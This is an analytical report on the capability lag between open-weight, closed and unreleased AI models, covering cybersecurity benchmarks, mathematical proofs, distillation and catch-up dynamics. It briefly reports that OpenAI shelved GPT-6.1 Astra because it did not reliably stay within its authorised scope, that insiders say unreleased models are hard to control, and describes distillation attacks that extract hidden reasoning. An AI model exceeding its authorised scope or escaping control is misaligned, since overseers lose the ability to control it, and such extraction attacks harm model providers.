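Epoch's figure is longer than AISI's four months on narrow tasks, but the two were measured differently. Epoch counted back from October, whereas AISI counted from one model's release date to the other's. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), which puts their release at around 28 August. The closed models that first scored above 160 came out in April, so AISI's method gives GLM-5.3 a lag of four to five months. The rest of Epoch's figure is the time between GLM-5.3's release and October, when no better open-weight model came out.

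The two organisations also tested different models on different tasks, so they could get different numbers even with identical methods. Some of the Cyber ECI scores come from only a few tests.

Results for GLM-5.3 also vary with the length of the task. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks of this kind by itself. On this test, then, an open-weight model caught up with a major advance in under five months. Anthropic presents the result as a warning, but it had no obvious commercial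 reason to make its competitor Z.ai look this strong.

GLM-5.3 did much worse on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, in which a model has to plan a long attack and recover when part of it fails. It completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* (2026). These results can't be used to calculate the lag, because the scenarios differed and the closed models may be newer than Mythos Preview. But they are consistent with AISI's finding that open-weight models are further behind on long attacks than on narrow tasks.

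### Other long tasks and visual reasoning

Mozilla estimates a shorter lag for long tasks outside cybersecurity than this pattern would suggest. It fitted curves to METR's time horizons and found that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware. It also estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

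If both rates continued, the lag would shrink by 1.6 months with each doubling of task length and disappear after fewer than three doublings. That is a strong conclusion to draw from limited data. A reader of Ihle and colleagues' study noted in 2026 that METR had last tested a Chinese model, Kimi K2, in November 2025 and found a horizon of 58 minutes. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months is for tasks of 8 to 12 hours, so that part of the curve is an extrapolation unless METR has since tested much stronger open-weight models. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

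Visual reasoning has a longer lag. Epoch AI tested models on 60 photographs of people's progress assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months, and open-weight models were about 7 months behind. If the top score had risen steadily, a 7-month lag would have meant a gap of about 36 percentage points.

Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its staff's work, including making graphics and writing short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with that. This supports the suspicion that benchmarks understate the lag on real work, but 11 tasks from one employer are too few to estimate by how much.

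### What an individual can run

Few people can run the best open-weight models, though anyone may download them. The weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, and several machines for a service with many users. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla describes such a model as open but not runnable by most people who have it.

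Smaller models are easier to run but weaker. In Mozilla's figures from 1 September 2026, the best open-weight model of any size was 3 points behind the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best that fits on a single server was about 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was about 23 points behind. A model that fits on a single chip may still be far too large for a home computer. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on one Nvidia B300, but it needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, several times what a gaming graphics card has.

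Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. That estimate is over a year old, and much larger models have since taken the open-weight lead, so it may not hold in December 2026. It is still the most direct estimate of the lag for someone who wants to run a model at home.

Most people who want to use a model like Kimi K3 will therefore rent it from a hosting company, much as they would rent a closed model. They get the full capability, but they depend on the host to keep offering it. Companies and governments with their own servers can run it themselves.

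The table below lists the main estimates. A lag "at release" is the time between the closed model's release and that of the open-weight model that matched it.

| Source | Date | Type of task | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | Leading open-weight and closed models | 4–6 months, across score levels |
| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | Leading open-weight and closed models | 8–10 months, across score levels |
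| AISI | January–September 2025 | Cybersecurity | Open-weight models from that period | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months at release |
| AISI | July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months at release |
| CAISI | July 2026 | 15 benchmarks in several subjects | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months at release |
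| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months at release |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | 291 cybersecurity tasks | Open-weight and closed models | 5.7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | METR time horizons | Open-weight and closed models | 4.4 months, from fitted curves |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight and closed models | About 7 months |
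| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 and closed models from spring 2026 | 6–7 months, counted to October |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | General capability on a consumer graphics card | Small open-weight models and the frontier | Up to 12 months |

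## How far are the laboratories' unreleased models ahead of released ones?

OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly have unreleased models that are stronger than anything they sell, but nobody outside the two companies has measured by how much. The few cases with usable dates give only minimum lead times. Anthropic took at least two months to offer the public a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. By early December 2026, OpenAI had been using an unreleased mathematics model for three months, and there was still no sign of a public equivalent.

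### What the companies have said since 2024

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told *Fortune* that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free". The news site The Decoder inferred that no major leap was imminent, in *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*. The critic Gary Marcus took her remark as confirmation that the technology had reached a plateau.

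Both inferences were wrong. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later, and the best released score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 29 points in under two years. Murati may still have been right about the gap at the time. A small gap means a company has released most of what it has, which is little help in predicting how good its next model will be.

OpenAI described a clearer gap in July 2025, when its researchers announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in the hardest mathematics contest for school students. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said OpenAI had no plans to release a model like it for several months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). GPT-5, released in August, was unrelated to the experimental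 model, so its users did not get OpenAI's best mathematics model.

The claims were much stronger by September 2026. Five days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

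### Why outsiders can't calculate the lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between two public events. Laboratories seldom publish the date on which they first had a model of a given strength, so we usually can't calculate the same lag for unreleased models. We usually can't calculate the capability gap either, because laboratories rarely publish comparable test scores for these models and outsiders can't run the tests themselves.

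We can sometimes work out the delay between a company's first known internal use of a model and the release of a public model about as strong. This figure is nearly always a minimum, because the company had probably been using the model for a while before outsiders heard of it. If no comparable model is public yet, the delay is still growing.

Even a known date of first use can be misleading, because a laboratory may start using a model before it has finished training it. OpenAI began training its mathematics model on 28 August 2026. On 21 September it said that the model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*). The model was presumably stronger on 21 September than when the company first used it.

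The companies have trouble measuring these models too. In August, Anthropic published a risk report describing an internal system called Model 2. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

### Five known cases

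| Model | Status | First known internal use | First public model of similar strength | Main evidence of its strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted release on 7 April 2026 | Before 7 April | Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, except in filtered subjects | Anthropic's security tests and use by more than 40 organisations |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Unreleased | By August | Unclear | Anthropic's description of its internal tests |
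| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unreleased | 1 September | None known | A Navier–Stokes proof and 722 manuscripts |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreleased; OpenAI shelved its release in September | By September | None known | OpenAI's plan to sell it as Astra's successor |
| Research version of Claude | Unreleased | By August, or 6 October for the work on the Riemann hypothesis | None known | A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

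These may be fewer than five models. OpenAI had not named its mathematics model when it published the manuscripts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so it could be GPT-6.1 Astra or a closely related model. The Riemann announcement did not specify a version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and that version may differ from the research version that Anthropic described in August.

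Model 2 is weak evidence of a gap in December. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks, and generating data. Anthropic saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tests, but a smaller one than between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and either may have overtaken Model 2.

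GPT-6.1 Astra was much closer to being a product. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI named it among the models it was holding back, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026). Version numbers are a poor guide to capability, so the model may not be the modest step up from GPT-6 Astra that its name suggests.

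### How long the public waited for a model like Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software, but refused to release it to the public because of the hacking risk. Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands. That is at least 40 times as many if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 or more, though the counts also depend on how much code each model searched.

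Anthropic released Fable 5, which iTnews called a Mythos-class model, on 9 June. The delay was therefore

9 June − 7 April = 63 days.

The true delay was longer, because 7 April is only the date of the restricted release. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Anthropic had already been testing the model internally and had given it to a smaller group of outsiders. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, August 2025) says that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. If Mythos Preview spent two months inside Anthropic before 7 April, the full delay was about four months.

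The end date is also debatable, because it depends on what counts as a similar model. Mythos Preview stood out most for its skill in cybersecurity, but Fable 5's filters sent cybersecurity questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. The open-weight GLM-5.3, released around 28 August, roughly matched Mythos Preview's rate of complete attacks on ExploitBench. By that standard, the delay was about 143 days.

But OpenAI may have come close much sooner. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 scored within 3 points of Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Safeguards may have kept ordinary customers from using all of that capability. Graham had expected other companies to need between 6 and 18 months to release similar models, but on these two tests they needed less than five months.

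The known delay for GPT-6 Astra was shorter. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reported that by 1 August OpenAI had used "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" to solve research problems. OpenAI began releasing Astra 33 days later, on 3 September. In July, an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. If that model was Astra, the delay was at least seven weeks.

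If each model had one to three months of internal use before the first date we know of, the delays for Astra and Mythos Preview were between two and five months. That range is a rough guess from two cases, and it covers only models whose level of capability eventually became available to the public. OpenAI started using its mathematics model on 1 September, so its delay had reached 93 days by 3 December and was still growing.

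These figures also give a rough estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier when it includes unreleased models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag is measured from the release of Fable 5.1. If a laboratory had reached Kimi's level internally two to five months before that release, Kimi was five to eight months behind on 3 December. Adding the mathematics model's 93 days to Kimi's would not give a valid estimate, because the mathematics model may be far above Kimi's level.

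### What outsiders have checked in mathematics

The public can learn most about unreleased models from mathematics, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Proofs written in the programming language Lean are easier to check, because a computer can check every step.

| Result | Made public in 2026 | Model | Independent checking by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
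| Disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture | May | Unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI says it has inspired further research |
| Ten results in mathematics and computer science | By 1 August | Internal version of Astra | OpenAI published Lean code that outsiders can run |
| At least 67.2% of the Riemann zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6% | August | Research version of Claude | Two outside specialists examined the paper, and Anthropic published a Lean proof |
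| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | 8 September | OpenAI's mathematics model | Mathematicians think it correct but have not fully vetted it |
| 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results | 6 October | Unreleased OpenAI model, apparently the same one | Uneven, with many results unconfirmed |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Research version of Claude | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the formal proof |

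The Riemann proof has been checked the most thoroughly. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the points where a particular function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The locations of these points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean code.

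Outsiders had to check both that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis and that the proof is correct, because a program can be logically valid and still prove the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed both on 21 November. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that proof checkers written separately from Lean's own accepted the result. One repeat check with Lean's standard checker was still running on 22 November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Bloomberg that he had verified the code on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications (Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

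The remaining doubts are mostly about how well the proof is understood and whether it will be recognized. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nobody had published a complete, readable version of the proof by December, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

The Navier–Stokes proof is less settled. The problem asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI published a proof that they can, in both written and Lean versions. Mathematicians believe the 166-page manuscript is technically correct but have learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A report from the news agency AFP on 20 November, published by Gulf News as *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped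 solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, still described the proof as not fully vetted.

Some of the 722 manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that those without one may contain errors. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times. Two of the manuscripts claim that the zeta function has no zeros beyond certain boundaries, which is a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* reports that Alexander Dunn, a specialist whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said in October that he believed the weaker of the two claims was correct.

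The Riemann proof has since shown that both claims are true. All the relevant zeros lie on one line, so none lie beyond OpenAI's boundaries, and the proportion on the line is 100%, well above Claude's August figure of 67.2%. Specialists may still find faults in the earlier arguments for the two claims.

### How much of the lead comes from the model?

Checking a proof in Lean can show that it is valid, but not which model found it, how much people helped, or how many other attempts failed.

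The amount of computing power OpenAI used is the biggest complication in judging its lead from the Navier–Stokes result. According to a Moneycontrol report that Rai cites, OpenAI ran more than 10,000 copies of its system for 88 hours, producing about 130 billion tokens. Those tokens would cost about $5.2 million at the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. Few customers could spend that much on one problem, so some of the apparent lead may come from OpenAI's budget.

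Public models had also helped people make progress on related problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked on them for almost a year, using Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI benefited from his and Alpöge's private drafts. OpenAI denies that it accessed their data, but says that the rumours and a "step change" in its internal model's performance led it to try.

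The October manuscripts are more informative about the model than the ten results from August, because we know roughly how many problems it was given. OpenAI gave it about 4,000, and the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 groups of results came from one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on roughly 9% of the problems. OpenAI said that each of the August results had cost less than $2,000, but Willison noted that it did not say how many unsuccessful attempts it had paid for.

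Researchers could measure the gap by giving a public model the same 4,000 problems and the same computing power, but OpenAI did not publish its prompts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and reproduce the results.

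In Anthropic's case, it is harder to tell how much human guidance contributed. In August an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and then mostly sent it encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis but raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line. It used 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,240 at Fable 5.2's price. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

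The proof came three months later, but this time a professional number theorist directed the work. Alpöge says that he steered Claude towards the right setting, and that Claude then supplied the decisive step and "far outpaced" him near the end. His published timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). A better model, better guidance and more computing power probably all contributed to the improvement since August.

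An unreleased model could be far ahead of released ones in mathematics but only slightly ahead at ordinary office work. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, and a computer can check a formal proof more reliably than it can judge a business plan or a legal argument.

### What Axios's sources can support

On 24 November Axios reported on the debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with it. According to Business Today, they described unreleased models far more capable than the public ones and said that researchers had not found reliable ways to control them in testing. Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release* reports that some insiders thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

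So many sources make it very likely that the debate is real and that people close to the work believe the gap is large. OpenAI had also confirmed part of the story six days earlier, when it named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back. In replies to Axios, neither Anthropic's spokesperson nor OpenAI's disputed that stronger models exist. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI's said that new safety requirements could slow releases.

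The sources are much less useful for estimating the size of the gap. "Far more capable" could describe two months of progress or a year, and readers can't tell which without test scores. Axios did not name the employees, as International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* points out, so outsiders can't tell who had used the models and who was repeating colleagues' beliefs. Employees who talk to a reporter about a danger are also likely to be more worried than those who don't.

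OpenAI has started to publish some figures of its own. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released data on 22 November about its progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data before developers train it for particular tasks. Regular figures like these could help outsiders follow internal progress, though pretraining results alone don't show what a finished model can do.

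### The cryptography warning

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to newer encryption standards immediately, citing discoveries by AI companies as well as progress in quantum computing. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The NSA and two other government bodies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

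This is stronger evidence than a company announcement alone, because the government received details the public did not and then acted on them. But it was already urging the same change, and a warning can be sensible even if the new weaknesses are minor. The importance of the findings remained unclear, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times republished as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

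Outsiders also can't tell from the findings how far ahead the unreleased models are. The companies withheld the exact discovery dates, so the delay can't be calculated, and nobody has shown that a public model would have failed to find the same weaknesses. According to Willison, Anthropic had already found some cryptographic weaknesses with Mythos Preview by the end of July, after spending $100,000 on tokens. Those may have been less serious, but they show that a model could find such weaknesses before December.

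Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a result by an unreleased Claude model about the mathematics behind two of the newer encryption standards. A US official told the *Journal* that the warning concerned a different discovery. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that outside cryptographers examined Anthropic's result and concluded that it was very far from a practical attack.

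### Reasons to doubt that the gap is large

Competition gives companies a strong reason to release their models. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, who may leave for a competitor with a newer one. Releases in spring and summer 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview to the public in April, but nine weeks later it was selling a comparable model with filters. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, but customers began to receive the model about a month after its first published results. GPT-6.1 Astra fits the pattern less well, since OpenAI was still holding it back in November.

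Some unreleased models also don't show what a company could sell. Laboratories train many versions to test ideas, and one that excels at proofs may be unreliable or too expensive for everyday use. Counting every experiment as a finished product withheld from the public would exaggerate the gap. But an experimental model can still make discoveries and speed up research inside the company, so it counts towards the frontier even if the company couldn't sell it.

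The companies also benefit when people believe they have something extraordinary in reserve. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. Anthropic's commercial interest can't affect whether a proof passes an independent check, so that result is much better evidence than a chief executive's description of the next model. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to dismiss as promotion, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. It shows that OpenAI took the model's safety problems seriously, but a model can be unsafe to sell without being far ahead of those already on sale.

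## What makes these gaps widen or narrow?

Open-weight developers stay within about half a year of the best released closed models because copying an advance takes fewer resources than making one. They don't catch up permanently because they have much less computing power and get good training material later. The gap between released and unreleased models depends more on what a few companies decide to sell, and when. A single change can narrow one gap and widen the other. Better protection against copying, for example, could make closed laboratories more willing to release a model and also make that model harder for open-weight developers to match.

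### How followers catch up

To match a stronger model, a developer first needs to know how to train one, and much of that knowledge is public. Interconnects, a newsletter and podcast on open models, describes each stage of the published recipe for GLM-5. Z.ai fine-tuned a base model on example answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The reinforcement learning focused first on reasoning, then on work with tools, then on general use. Another lab can follow the same order without repeating all the experiments that led to it.

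Closed laboratories publish less, but a release still shows rivals what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several laboratories likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, though they move in both directions and the richest laboratories pay best. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Chinese laboratories partly make up for their lower pay by building openly on each other's work. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) argues that this spreads good ideas faster than private conversations in Silicon Valley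 do. Lambert has worked on open models at the research institute Ai2.

Followers also use less computation to train their models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1. But a more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If everyone halves the computation needed for training, a laboratory with ten times as much computing power as its rivals keeps that advantage.

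### How much does distillation help?

Distillation is the one route that clearly helps followers more than leaders. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model on the answers. The most useful training material is the reasoning trace, the working that the teacher writes before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic hide these traces, so distillers look for ways to extract them.

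Anthropic accuses Alibaba of making Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then fine-tuning Qwen models on the results. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported 16 million from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Moonshot has denied building its models this way.

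The benefit depends on the skill and the size of the student. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8 | 49.1 |
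| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student model kept most of its teacher's skill at mathematics but lost more than half of the teacher's science score. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably less than tenfold.

US security agencies think distillation matters more than that. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls it the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. Lambert disagrees, arguing in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (posted as natolambert) that it mainly supplies example answers for the early fine-tuning stage and that most of the work comes afterwards. The strongest model also often isn't the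 best teacher, and Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

Two experiments partly support Lambert's view. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 to reason by reinforcement learning, with no prior exposure to reasoning traces, and it scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics test. A developer with Microsoft's resources, at least, can therefore reach a high level without copying anyone's reasoning.

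The other experiment comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that distillation is dangerous. *Combatting adversarial distillation* compares a student trained on a teacher's exact reasoning with one trained on what ordinary users see, including summaries of that reasoning. The first student usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it was ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the second student did better at smaller ones, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. This fits Lambert's view that later training reduces the early advantage. But both students learned from the teacher, so the experiment can't show how well a student would do without distillation.

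New defences should soon provide a better test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers now get 90 to 99% less data from Claude. In OpenAI's tests, one kind of attack on hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI introduced on 17 November. Both companies measured their own defences, and Anthropic has said it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round its own.

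Until OpenAI's defences against distillation caught up with Anthropic's, developers who trained their models on Claude's outputs could switch to OpenAI's models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report that Moonshot relied heavily on Astra's outputs for Kimi K3.1 Pro after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has published evidence for this. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro less than eight weeks after Astra's release, which is enough time to fine-tune a model on Astra's answers but probably too little to train a new one from scratch.

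If the security agencies are right, open-weight models should fall further behind in 2027, once developers have used up the data they already collected. If the lag instead stays at four to six months, distillation was probably never the main reason followers kept up.

### What holds followers back

The largest obstacle is computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments, so a poorer laboratory tests fewer ideas and trains smaller models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says Chinese companies can get more computing power by smuggling chips, renting machines abroad, or making chips at home.

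Training also takes time. Epoch points out that a follower who understood a new closed model perfectly on its release day might still need three months to train an equivalent. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after the closed model it matched, so Moonshot had presumably already started most of the work.

Reinforcement learning adds another obstacle because it needs training environments. An environment is a simulated task, such as fixing a faulty program or working through a set of company accounts, with a way to mark the result. Programming environments are fairly easy to build, since plenty of code is public and a computer can test whether a program works. Environments for law, accounting and healthcare depend more on private records and expert judgement.

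*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in which the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments and followers buy them later at a steep discount.

Even a small amount of this material may help considerably. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on a test of professional work. Mercor sells such data, so the claim also promotes its product, and a score that nearly doubles can still be low. But if the result holds up, followers are weak at professional work partly because they lack data that they could buy.

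The lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their weights. Meta has moved away from open releases and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, while Baidu moved towards them after DeepSeek-R1. If Moonshot had not published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the lag on 3 December could have been as long as 177 days, the figure for Amazon's Ergo, instead of 93. Moonshot also planned about two weeks of exclusive hosting before publishing the weights, according to Lambert and Brand (2026) in *Podcast #21* and earlier episodes. Such a delay adds directly to the lag, even though the model is already finished.

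### Cycles, specialised work or computing power?

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a closed laboratory finds a new approach to training and narrowing as others work out what it did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras. Progress came first from larger models, then from reasoning, and since late 2025 from agents that carry out long tasks with tools. In each new era, open-weight models took about half as long as in the previous one to match that era's first leading closed model.

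The leaders have sped up too, so this doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are rapidly closing in on the frontier. The last column below divides the catch-up time by the average interval between leading closed releases.

| Era | Closed model to match | Catch-up time | Interval between leading releases | Catch-up time in release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | About 510 days | 213 days | 2.4 |
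| Reasoning | o1-preview (September 2024) | About 258 days | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 146 days | 51 days | 2.9 |

Followers have needed between two and three release intervals every time. They now reach old milestones sooner, but by then the leaders have made about as many new releases as before. The halving of the lag therefore can't be extended to predict when it will disappear. Followers may still have made progress, because each release may now be a smaller step. The comparison also covers only three eras, and the authors chose where each one began and which tests to count.

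Lambert expects the overall lag to stay at six to nine months. He thinks open-weight models will stay close in programming but struggle in specialised work, where good environments are private and expensive. Some evidence for this comes from a new version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, published in October 2026, which gives half its weight to professional work and science. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked about fourth on the old version but behind eight closed models on the new one. Moonshot's own figures also put Kimi about 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra on a set of scientific computing tasks.

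However, Lambert also expects the next GLM and Kimi models to make substantial gains on the new index within a few months, which would look much like another cycle. The two accounts differ on what happens after that. If Cloutier and colleagues are right, open-weight models should match the first strong closed agents for law or accounting about as quickly as they matched Opus 4.5, including on private tests. Lambert's account implies that they will stay close in programming but remain further behind in professional work, improving there mainly when the relevant environments become cheap.

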